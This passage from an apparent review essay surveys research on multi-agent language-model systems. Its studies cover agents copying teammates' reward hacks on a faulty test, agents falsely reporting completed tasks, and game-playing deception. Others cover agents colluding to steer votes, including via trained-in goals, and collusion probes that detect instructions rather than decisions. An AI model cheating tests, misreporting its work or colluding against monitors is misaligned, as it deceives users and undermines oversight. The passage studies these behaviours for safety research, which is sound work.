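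If agents respond to the quality of reasons, they should follow correct peers more readily than mistaken ones. Hao and colleagues found some of this selectivity in GPT-4o. After they adjusted for how many peers supported an agent's first answer, agents switched from a wrong answer to a peer's correct one in 33% of cases where one was available, and from a correct answer to a peer's wrong one in 24%. This selectivity is hard to strengthen with instructions. Of the previously published methods that Hussain and Nielbo tested, the best one tells the model to reflect before answering. It helped models keep 7.9 points more of their correct general-knowledge answers when peers were wrong, but made them 15.3 points less likely to accept a correction when peers were right.

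Having models reason step by step after reading their peers improved both figures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only in subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer themselves. In those subjects, at least, the reasoning an agent writes after reading its peers can affect what it decides.

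## Coordination and the spread of cheating in groups of agents

Agents in a group can affect one another without exchanging messages. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied this with a guessing game. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many are playing. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

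Agents that all reason in the same way may never win. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 247. If they all guess 25, the total is 250, and if they all switch to 24, it is 240. They could reach 247 if seven guessed 25 and three guessed 24. Riedl wanted to know whether groups develop this kind of division of labour, and whether it gives the group a measurable property that no single agent has.

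### Information that only the group provides

The property Riedl measured is synergy, which is information that several sources provide together but not separately. The standard example is the logical operation "exclusive or". Two agents each toss a fair coin, and a light goes on if the results differ. Seeing one coin leaves the chance of the light being on at 50%, so one coin gives 0 bits of information about the light. Seeing both coins settles the matter, which is worth 1 bit. If I(X; Y) is the information that X gives about Y, then

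I(X₁; Y) = 0, I(X₂; Y) = 0, I(X₁, X₂; Y) = 1

One of Riedl's tests applies this idea to a group over time. Let Vₜ be the group's error in round t, meaning its total minus the target, and let Xₖ,ₜ be agent k's guess. The score is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

The first term measures how well the group's current error predicts its next one. The sum adds up how well each agent's guess alone predicts that next error. In the coin example, if the light always stays the same from one round to the next, the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If the two coins always match and the light follows them, the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because the formula counts the shared information twice. A positive score therefore suggests synergy, but a negative one doesn't rule it out.

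Information estimates from short runs tend to be too high, so Riedl compared each score with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which keeps the round's total but destroys any stable roles. Another moves blocks of rounds to different times, which disrupts how the agents' behaviour develops together.

Each of three conditions had 200 groups. In the first, agents read only the instructions for the game. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. In the third, agents had personas and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

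The typical score, after correction for the shuffled scores, was above zero in all three conditions. Personas gave the agents more stable habits, with some consistently guessing higher than others, and the third prompt strengthened this effect. The third prompt was the only condition in which the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error better than in shuffled data. But the best pair among the three predicted it about as well, so the agents seem to have become more aligned without forming complicated three-way relationships. The groups won about equally often in all three conditions. Riedl found that neither synergy alone nor redundancy alone (information that several agents share) predicted success, but groups with both did better.

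### How much the scores establish

The evidence for synergy is weaker than the pooled results suggest. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the whole-minus-parts test at the 5% level, fewer than chance alone should produce. The test that combined all 600 groups was highly significant, probably because a few groups had extremely small p-values.

The estimates are also coarse. Because the runs were short, Riedl reduced every guess and every error to two values, low and high. A check with three values used a related test for synergy between pairs of agents. When Riedl removed steady trends over time, only the first two conditions showed synergy. When he instead subtracted the behaviour of simple programs that halve the range after each round, only the third did. The second baseline addresses the possibility that the feedback itself could create apparent synergy. If the total is too high,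 every agent is told this and guesses lower. The next error is then easy to predict from the last one but hard to predict from any one agent's guess.

The model matters too. Groups running on Llama-3.1-8B won 5.5–14% of their games, compared with 51–75% for three stronger models. One of those, Qwen3, often reasoned in circles about what the other agents were doing, until Riedl told it to repeat its last guess if it kept changing its answer. All these results come from one toy game that suits the measure unusually well.

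Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a general criterion under which a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This makes claims of emergence testable, but components can still explain emergent behaviour. Anyone who knows both coins and the rule for the light can explain the light completely. Synergy excludes only explanations that treat the parts separately and add up the results, much like the SHAP scores that Zhu and colleagues criticised. Riedl and Rosas apply the measure to attention heads inside a single model, describing work in which synergy was highest in the middle layers and removing high-synergy heads did more damage than removing redundant ones. By their definition, behaviour can be emergent inside one network even if the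 heads and how they combine explain it.

A simpler experiment also shows a difference at the group level. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each choose between two services, and they complete all eight jobs if at least six choose service A and at least two choose service B. The researchers gave the agents either one shared random number or a different number each. In two of the four models, the agents chose each service about equally often under both conditions, but the groups' results differed markedly. Agents that react in the same way to the same number crowd onto one service. This correlation between agents' choices, like the correlation between debaters' errors, is a property of the group that no single agent's activations contain.

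### Locating the agent responsible

Researchers can also treat each agent as a component and look for the one responsible for the group's behaviour. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) give each agent a small piece of a hidden flag, and the agents talk in pairs about which country the flag belongs to. To find out which agent matters most, the researchers replace one agent's piece with a more informative one and track the effect on the whole group. This resembles activation patching, but it changes what an agent sees instead of its activations.

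In one group of eight, the method correctly predicted which agent's new piece would help most, and the group's accuracy rose from 25% to 100%. The method helped less in larger groups. Replacing the pieces of one in every eight agents improved average accuracy by about 40% in groups of eight, but by only 17% in groups of 128. This may be partly because the researchers scored every group after ten rounds, so corrections may not have spread as far through the largest groups.

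Pavlova and Tanaka explain the results for large groups through the mix of evidence instead. Some pieces point clearly to the wrong country, and agents who see them tend not to change their minds. If a share a of all pieces is misleading in this way, the chance that a group of N agents has none of them is

(1 − a)ᴺ

With a = 10%, the chance that a group has no agents who keep repeating the wrong answer is 66% for a group of four but only 0.1% for a group of 64. Large groups therefore almost always contain some of these agents and tend to split instead of agreeing. This explanation doesn't refer to any particular agent, but it depends on how individual agents weigh what they see against what they hear.

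### Copying a teammate's cheat

Hundreds of agents joined the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but nobody can rerun that incident with one detail changed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, a milder kind of misbehaviour that is easier to repeat, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code to satisfy that test, which the instructions forbade.

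Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' programs, where an automatic check had marked each one accepted or rejected. Among agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

The jump from 7% to 94% isn't all due to the teammate's cheat. The team instructions also contained an extra sentence, which explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In other experiments, Vaid varied what the agents read:

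| What the agent read | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem and rules only | 7% |
| Also the sentence about acceptance, with no teammates' work | 44% |
| One accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But the sentence about acceptance clearly accounts for a good part of the increase.

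Vaid considers two explanations for the rest. An accepted cheat may work as permission, since it shows that the system tolerates cheating. It also provides a method, by showing the agent code that passes where every correct program fails. Reversing an acceptance had an effect even though the code stayed the same, which supports the first explanation. Agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second. A lone agent that saw a working cheat with no named author cheated in 12 of 60 cases instead of 4, and attributing the code to an accepted teammate made no further difference. Permission and method probably both contribute, in proportions that depend on what else the agent has read.

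Agents that saw an accepted cheat on one problem were more likely to cheat on the next, but most of this effect disappeared when the text that had caused it was removed. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record.

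Other models reacted differently to the same text. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. GPT-5.6 Terra cheated 58% of the time when the record contained one accepted cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, also found that cheating passes between agents. But Claude Opus 4.7 copied far more than GPT-5.5 in their tests, so neither developer's models are always more resistant.

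Vaid's experiments nearly pass the origin test, because they trace differences in cheating to particular lines in the context. They don't explain why those lines have such a large effect on GPT-5.6 Luna and none on Claude Opus 5.5.

### Cheating in networks

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw its six neighbours' latest programs, without labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest work. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On the first of two problems, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% after three rounds.

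The comparison between 44% and 2% is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted records. Beyond the planted cheater's six neighbours, an agent's exposure depended on what other agents had already done. Failure may also have encouraged cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when the record was empty. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules despite the planted cheaters, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

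A simple model borrowed from epidemics separates what the agent contributes from what the network contributes. Suppose k other agents can see each program, and seeing one cheat makes an agent cheat with probability p. Each cheat then leads to about

R = k × p

new ones. With six neighbours and p = 0.3, R is 1.8 and cheating grows. With three neighbours and the same p, R is 0.9 and it dies out. The model ignores overlapping neighbours and agents who start cheating without an example, but it makes the division of labour clear. Looking inside the network could help explain p, which depends on the weights and on what the agent reads. It can't explain k, which the developer chooses.

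Warnings change p through the context, and their timing matters. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated when the record carried no labels, compared with 82% when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. With a single cheater and no labels, a second warning removed nearly all the remaining cheating. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, a precaution that requires no knowledge of the model.

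### Diffusion of responsibility

Cheating spreads when agents copy something they see. A team can also fail because each agent leaves a problem for another to deal with. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Both goals can't be met. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 patients at $4,000 each. Sending the other 73 home costs $500 each, which gives

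(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between catching cases and saving money. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams wrote programs that caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than those written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer could not have predicted either result from how the model behaves when it works alone.

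To explain the gap, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Many agents in teams worked only on their own module, which is sensible if another agent is checking the whole program, but often none was. Across the five models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. Adjusting for the three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so they statistically accounted for 84% of it.

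I would not take the 84% literally. The model that labelled the transcripts was given each program's performance, which may have influenced its labels even though it had to quote evidence for them. Trying to fix the program is also very close to the outcome it is supposed to explain. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

Changing how the team works gives better evidence. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements. Together, these measures brought teams back to roughly the level of single agents on the sepsis task. Group chats and peer review among agents did not reliably do this, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The document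 seems to have worked by making each programmer more cautious, since it did not increase testing.

### Agents that work for different people

Agents in a shared environment may also serve different users. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single coordinator serving all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The teams did worse overall in all four environments. For example, when researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Larger teams also left more of the work undone. As teams running on Claude Sonnet 5 grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%.

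Two of the environments show why it matters whether information has reached the model. In the first, personal assistants placed a shared order or booking, and one user had a special request, such as only a side dish. In 94–99% of cases, the request was sent to the agent that completed the order, but it was in that agent's context when it did so in only 47–67%, because the scaffold had not yet delivered the message. The agents honoured the request 56–68% of the time when it was in the context and 19–36% when it wasn't.

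A model has no representation of a message that was never delivered to it, so a probe cannot read one to explain why the model failed to act on the message. The remedy was a change to the software. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, and Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when they reran the cases unchanged.

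In the second environment, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic. When a patient's details arrived over several calls and Opus 5's team missed the deadline, the acting agent had all the relevant facts 57% of the time, so missing information was often not the problem. New instructions, including one against offering urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, raised the team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator's rate was 84.3%, but it did not have the new instructions. The experiment shows how to get agents to act on what they know, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model when they fail to do so.

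### Why a model is susceptible

Vaid took a step towards an internal explanation by using a probe at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B to measure how much the activations resembled those produced by an explicit statement that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 is working alone and 1 is having permission, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. This fits the idea that acceptance works as permission, but the confidence intervals overlap a good deal, and Vaid did not change the activations to test whether they affect cheating.

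The causal evidence from agents working alone is stronger. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activations that represents a task going badly, using stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, going well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. In Qwen3.6-27B, activation along this direction rose as failures built up, and over the ten turns before the agent cheated on an impossible programming task.

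On one task, subtracting a moderate amount of the direction reduced cheating from 97% to 39%, while subtracting a random direction had no effect. Because the researchers scored complete runs, the result passes both the manipulation and trajectory tests, at least for that task. Doubling the amount stopped the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the agent instead repeatedly claimed that a failing test had passed. The amounts that worked were also about ten times as large as the natural rise before a cheat, so the direction probably explains only part of the behaviour. In GPT-OSS-20B, activation along the direction was equally high in agents that cheated and in agents that failed honestly.

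This direction might help explain why seeing honest teammates fail made Vaid's agents more likely to cheat. Reading about others' failures could move an agent's activations the same way its own failures do. But Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues studied agents without teammates, and none of these studies changed a model's activations to test whether cheating would spread less. More generally, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes the mechanisms behind agents' failures in realistic settings as largely unknown.

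Vaid's records would suit activation patching. Two contexts can contain the same cheat and differ only in whether the label is "accepted" or "rejected". If patching the activations at the label makes an agent cheat as often as a real acceptance does, a researcher could trace which later layers and positions carry the label's effect. Patching the activations at the code instead would test how much the method matters. A researcher could also repeat the network experiment with the permission direction removed from every agent, to see whether a lower p is enough to stop the spread.

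Models may differ in p because of how they were trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that models trained to work under an orchestrating agent learn to accept instructions from other agents and copy tactics that work, because a subagent that ignored other agents would earn less reward. Redwood reports no test of this hypothesis. A developer could test it by giving the same shared records to a model before and after such training. If the model copies more afterwards, a crosscoder could help find what changed.

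Testing for diffusion of responsibility would need a different comparison. The researcher could show the same alarming test result to an agent working alone and to one of eight programmer agents, then check whether the programmer's activations represent the danger to patients as clearly as the lone agent's do. If they do, the programmer has noticed the problem and is leaving it to someone else, and patching the tokens that describe its role should make it attempt a repair. If they don't, its role has affected what it notices, and giving it more authority to make repairs may not be enough.

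## Deception and collusion: does a probe read the instruction or the decision?

*AI Agent Behavioral Science* attributes deception, like negotiation and coordination, mainly to the system around a language model. Deception is also a natural case for looking inside the network, because a competent liar leaves little evidence in what it writes. Probes have detected deceptive agents with AUROCs close to 1, but those agents had usually read something that the honest ones had not, such as a secret role or an instruction to mislead. A probe that separates the two groups may therefore be detecting that text rather than the decision to deceive.

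### A secret role

In the game Among Us, a few players are secretly impostors. They kill the other players, called crewmates, while pretending to do the same chores. When someone reports a body, the survivors discuss who is responsible and vote on whom to eject. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version of the game with five crewmates and two impostors. The models received the rules and a role, but no examples of how to deceive.

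Golechha and Garriga-Alonso distinguish lying (intentionally saying something false) from deception (any statement or action meant to mislead). An impostor that turns the discussion to a true but irrelevant fact deceives without lying. To label the data, they had GPT-4o-mini read what each player had seen and written, and score the text for lying and deception.

They then trained probes on layer 20 of Phi-4, Microsoft's 40-layer model. The training texts mostly came from outside the game and included answers written after an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest. One probe trained on texts from outside the game detected lying in the game with an AUROC of 0.94 and deception with 0.99.

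The second figure is less impressive than it looks because, as Golechha and Garriga-Alonso note, the deception label is very correlated with being an impostor, and each player's prompt states its role. A probe could therefore score almost perfectly by recognising a prompt that calls for dishonesty, and some of its training texts contained such prompts. This might explain why the score for lying was lower, since impostors sometimes tell the truth to gain trust, and a probe that detects the role would flag those statements too. Two sparse-autoencoder features also detected deception well, but steering with them did not make the model lie less, so they fail the manipulation test.

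Some researchers label statements as lies based on the speaker's role. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) uses Mafia, a similar game, to compare how easily a reader can pick out the deceivers among language models and among people. It counts everything a mafia player says as a lie. This shortcut works for that comparison, but a probe that recognised only the role would get a perfect score on data labelled this way.

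*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses Among Us data in which each statement has one label for the speaker's role and another for whether the statement is false given what the speaker knew. A probe that detects only the role will fail on honest impostors and lying crewmates. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers told models in that role to assert particular falsehoods, which make up a quarter of the 6,464 statements. These falsehoods help test whether a probe detects false statements, but they are less useful for studying a decision to deceive because the crewmates did not choose to lie.

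### What counts as deceptive

The data in *Telling FIBS* leave out statements that mislead without saying anything false, which may make up most of the deception in some games. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us with Llama 3.2 and had a language model classify what the players said. It labelled 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened," and only 2.2% as falsification. A probe trained on outright lies might miss most of these impostors' deception.

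However, equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates, who have little to hide, so the classifier may have picked up ordinary vagueness. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse pattern when models that can process images played Among Us in Minecraft. Their counts, summed over 192 games, put falsification at about 92% of the impostors' verbal deception and equivocation at about 1%. The two studies used different models and defined the categories differently, with Ahn and colleagues counting accusations against others as falsification. What a "deception probe" detects depends a good deal on such choices.

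The scaffold also affected how the impostors deceived and whether they won. Impostors that made a long-term plan told more falsehoods than those that chose each step separately. In another comparison, Ahn and colleagues kept the models fixed and changed only how the crewmates remembered and planned. With GPT-4.1-mini playing both sides, the impostors' win rate fell from 60% to 25%. With Qwen3.6-27B, it rose from 44% to 52%, which could be due to chance. The impostors' activations may have reflected the crewmates' new behaviour, but examining the impostors could not explain why the crewmates behaved differently.

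### False reports from working agents

Outside games, agents can deceive without being given a role that calls for it. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and music apps and put them under pressure, for example with a notice from someone in authority or a file that would not open. In one task, an agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher for completing the task.

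An automated judge compared each agent's reports with the record of what the agent had seen and done. It counted a run as deceptive if a report materially misled the user, whether or not the agent intended to. By this measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived the user in 25% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 in none of 472.

Most of the deceptive runs contained a falsification, meaning an explicit claim that the record contradicts. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to detect these claims and tested it on 332 Gemini runs, of which 37 contained one. The AUROC was 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 21 of the 37 runs (56.8%). With it set to flag 1%, the probe caught only 7 (18.9%).

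An airline would want to know how many of the alarms are right. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 turns and deceives in 1% of them. At the 2% setting, the probe would flag about 57 of the 100 deceptive turns and 198 of the 9,900 honest ones. The share of correct alarms is

(0.01 × 0.568) / (0.01 × 0.568 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.22

so nearly four in five alarms would be false. The stricter setting makes this worse. It halves the number of false alarms but removes two thirds of the correct ones, and the share of correct alarms falls to 16%.

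Even 22% is probably too high. Zhang and colleagues counted a deceptive run as caught if any part of it exceeded the threshold, but they set the false-alarm rate per turn. The calculation treats both as rates per turn, although the probe may have flagged some deceptive runs at a turn where the agent was being honest. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval for the 56.8% is about 41% to 71%.

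Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on activations from GLM-4.7-Flash, although the agent that deceived the user was Gemini. They replayed Gemini's runs through GLM, whose activations may reflect the conflict between a false report and the tool result before it. This could make GLM useful for auditing, but its activations cannot have caused anything that Gemini wrote.

The probe might also respond to circumstances that often precede a false report, such as a failed tool call. Runs where a tool failed and the agent admitted it, like the one with the unreadable label, would be a good control.

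Changing what the agents read is a more direct way to look for causes. Zhang and colleagues took 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived the user after receiving an authority notice at the start, and reran them with the notice delayed. When it arrived at turn 2, the model deceived the user in 12 of 23 runs. The delay may not account for the whole drop. They had selected the tasks because the model deceived the user the first time, so repeating them without any delay would probably also have produced fewer than 24 deceptions.

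### Collusion on instruction

When agents collude, a monitor has to detect deception without knowing how many agents are involved or which ones. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, NARCBench. In its main part, a committee of four agents votes between two options. In half of the runs, two of the agents are told to steer the vote towards the worse option and have a private channel to coordinate.

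A probe gives each of the four agents a score, and the monitor combines the scores. One method takes the highest. Another assumes two agents are colluding and subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 2.1, 1.7, 0.3 and −0.5, the first method gives 2.1 and the second gives 1.9 − (−0.1) = 2.0.

Rose and colleagues trained the probes on the committees, then tested them on a card game in which two players coordinated covertly. The best method for each of four open models had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Language models that read the games' transcripts could detect the collusion only if they had seen examples of it. The probes' scores slightly overstate their performance, because there were only 40 games per model and no method was best throughout, so someone who had to choose a method in advance might have done worse.

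The probes transferred only partly to other researchers' environments, where agents had colluded without being instructed to. In one of these, the agents stated their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a monitor that reads transcripts would have had little evidence of it. Rose and colleagues conclude that probes trained on instructed collusion may not fully capture uninstructed collusion. One possible reason is that in the training data, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did.

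### Agents that refuse to collude

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this explanation by adding agents that receive the instruction but refuse it. They reused the committee scenarios and had three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B discuss publicly for four rounds before the vote. The refusers got the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a note that they had decided not to collude. They refused in 681 of their 706 private replies.

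A monitor that detects the decision to collude should give refusers low scores. A probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method separated colluders from refusers about as well as guessing (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations drift from normal. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 19% of agents given no special instruction.

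A monitor that detects the instruction rather than the decision could still be useful. Suppose an attacker asks two refund agents to secretly approve false claims, and only one agrees. A monitor that flags both agents detects the attack but does not identify which one is approving false claims.

Mohsin and Rahman next trained their own probe. Its negative examples included refusers, agents that coordinated honestly in private, and agents that argued openly for the colluders' option. This probe separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00. But the refusers' prompts contained the extra note, so the probe could have succeeded by detecting an instruction without a refusal.

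To check, they removed the instruction and the private messages from every agent's context, kept the public messages, and recomputed the activations. The AUROC fell to 0.61. With two larger models, and on a second task in which agents reviewed code, it fell from about 1.00 to between 0.75 and 0.80.

Removing text changes the activations, so the 0.61 measures how much the public messages reveal on their own, not what the original activations contained. The probe had also never seen contexts with text removed in training. Another comparison avoids both problems by using runs in which the colluders kept their instruction but made no private deal and did not vote for the target. At a threshold with 1% false alarms, the probe flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% of the runs in which the colluders did act. Much of what the probe detected was therefore the instruction rather than the decision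 to act on it.

The usual test is to distinguish colluders from agents with no special instruction, which is easy. Mohsin and Rahman got an AUROC of 0.883 using only surface features such as message length and speaking order, without using the model or the content of the messages. The same features gave 0.542 for distinguishing colluders from refusers. Some evaluations are even easier because they score a run after the vote. A rule that checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option then has an AUROC of 0.990, but it can't detect collusion before the vote.

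### What each comparison can show

Mohsin and Rahman set out the general problem in a table of contrasts. Each contrast compares two groups of agents and lists the differences between them. Researchers can credit a probe's success to one of these differences only if the groups differ in nothing else, apart from what the agents write as a result of it.

Colluders differ from ordinary honest agents in at least their instruction, their goal and their decision to act. Suppose a probe adds 4 to an agent's score for having the instruction to collude and 1 for deciding to act on it. Colluders then score 5, agents that refuse score 4, and ordinary honest agents score 0. The AUROC for colluders against honest agents is 1, and it would still be 1 if the decision added nothing to the score.

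The table below gives two probes' AUROCs on some of the contrasts. One is the probe whose negative examples include refusers. Mohsin and Rahman trained the other on agents that were free to choose whether to collude.

| Groups compared | What differs | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, full context | Refusal note, goal, decision | 1.00 | 0.93 |
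| Colluders and refusers, without the instruction and private messages | What the agents wrote | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Joiners and refusers, all free to choose under the same prompt | Decision | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Agents with and without a collusive goal trained into their weights, same prompt | Weights, goal, decision | 0.995 | 0.928 |

The same reasoning applies to any claim that a component explains what an agent did. If two groups of agents have read different things, their activations will differ, and a researcher can usually find a direction that separates the two groups. Whether this direction is related to the agents' decisions depends on what else the researcher held constant.

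The twin refund agents are a contrast of this kind, because they have the same weights and differ by one extra note. The impostors and crewmates in Among Us are a much looser contrast, because they differ in role, aims and what they say. If the probe in that experiment mostly detected the role, it was detecting a fact about the scaffold, which had assigned the roles. So a measurement taken inside the network can describe the system around it. An operator who can see the prompts could learn the role by reading them.

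### Reading a decision

To separate the decision from the instruction, Mohsin and Rahman gave another set of agents the colluders' instruction and told them that joining was entirely their own choice. They counted 560 agents as refusing and 674 as clearly joining, which required agreeing in private and voting for the target. The instruction can't help a probe distinguish these two groups, since every agent had it. A probe trained on them separated joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.98 in scenarios left out of its training. It reached 0.73 on the original colluders and refusers with the instruction removed.

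The probe trained with refusers also responded to the choice. On a scale where messages from the non-colluding groups average 0, agents free to choose averaged 2.17 when they refused and 4.92 when they joined. Mohsin and Rahman say that most of this score follows the prompt. That seems too strong, because joining adds 2.75, slightly more than the refusers' average.

The decision that the probe reads may be one the agent has already written down. When the probe scores an agent's public message, the agent has usually told its partners in private whether it will join, and that reply is in its context. The probe's most serious false alarms fit this explanation, since they came from agents that had agreed in private to coordinate honestly. Mohsin and Rahman conclude that the probe picks up private agreement more than covert intent.

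A probe may have little to read any earlier. Two runs with exactly the same context have identical activations until the program samples a different word, so if one agent then joins and the other refuses, no probe could have distinguished them beforehand. At most, it could have read how likely the model was to join. Once the words differ, that difference is part of the context. These agents did not reason before replying, so their decision may have been little more than a probability, a random draw and a tendency to stay consistent with what they had already written.

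Researchers could test this by scoring the activations just before the private reply, running each prompt many times, and checking whether the score predicts how often the agent joins. If it does, a probe can detect the model's inclination before the agent commits.

The decision probe is still a weak alarm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected 19% of collusion attempts. Mohsin and Rahman raised this to 45% by adding several kinds of honest agent to its training data, but adding more joiners did not help. The probe that relies heavily on the instruction detected 86%.

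### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Mohsin and Rahman also took the direction found by the probe trained with refusers and erased it from the colluders' activations while the colluders wrote. Successful collusion fell from 41% of attempts to 26%, whereas it was 43% when a random direction was erased. An attempt succeeded if all the colluders voted for the target at the end of the discussion, so this result covers complete runs and passes the trajectory test as well as the manipulation test.

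Adding the direction to refusers did not make them collude, even at strengths that garbled their text. The direction is therefore not enough to produce collusion, although the model seems to use it when it colludes. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that it represents an active goal that the agent has not refused, which would explain why the probe still flags agents that never acted on their goal. They present this as an interpretation because they did not test it directly.

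### A goal in the prompt and a goal in the weights

The agents discussed so far got the goal of colluding from their prompts. Training can also put such a goal into a model's weights, where reading the prompt would not reveal it. Mohsin and Rahman did this by fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on the replies of colluding agents, with the instruction to collude removed. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy on the replies of agents that had coordinated honestly.

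They then gave all the agents the same honest prompt in ten new scenarios. In a pilot, agents with the collusive weights voted for the target 96% of the time, while the control agents and agents running the original model never did. Since the prompts were the same, the difference in behaviour must start with the weights.

Both probes detected the trained goal, although they were trained only on agents with instructions. In distinguishing agents with the trained goal from control agents, the probe trained with refusers had an AUROC of 0.995 and the decision probe had one of 0.928. The scores were nearly as high (0.991 and 0.891) for messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public. A classifier given only the agents' public words reached 0.807 on the full set of messages, so the activations contained information missing from the public discussion.

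Neither probe yet works reliably as an alarm. At the threshold chosen for instructed collusion, the probe trained with refusers flagged every run with the collusive weights, but also 21% of runs with the control weights and 28% with the original model. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive runs.

Fine-tuning on colluders' replies could also leave traces of their style, and the probes may have detected those traces rather than a goal. The control does not rule this out. Mohsin and Rahman contrast their result with a 2025 study by Boxo and colleagues, whose probes did little better than guessing (0.50 to 0.57) on a behaviour trained into the weights. Boxo and colleagues trained their probes on general examples, while Mohsin and Rahman used the same committee task. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference in results.

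If one direction responds to goals from both sources, a monitor could use it without knowing where the goal came from. But the monitor would fail the origin test. If an airline's refund agents set it off, the airline would need to know whether someone had planted a message or the model itself was at fault, because deleting the message would fix only the first problem. The airline could test this by rerunning the agents with the same weights but without the suspicious text. If they still colluded, it would have reason to suspect the weights.

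### Collusion that nobody asked for

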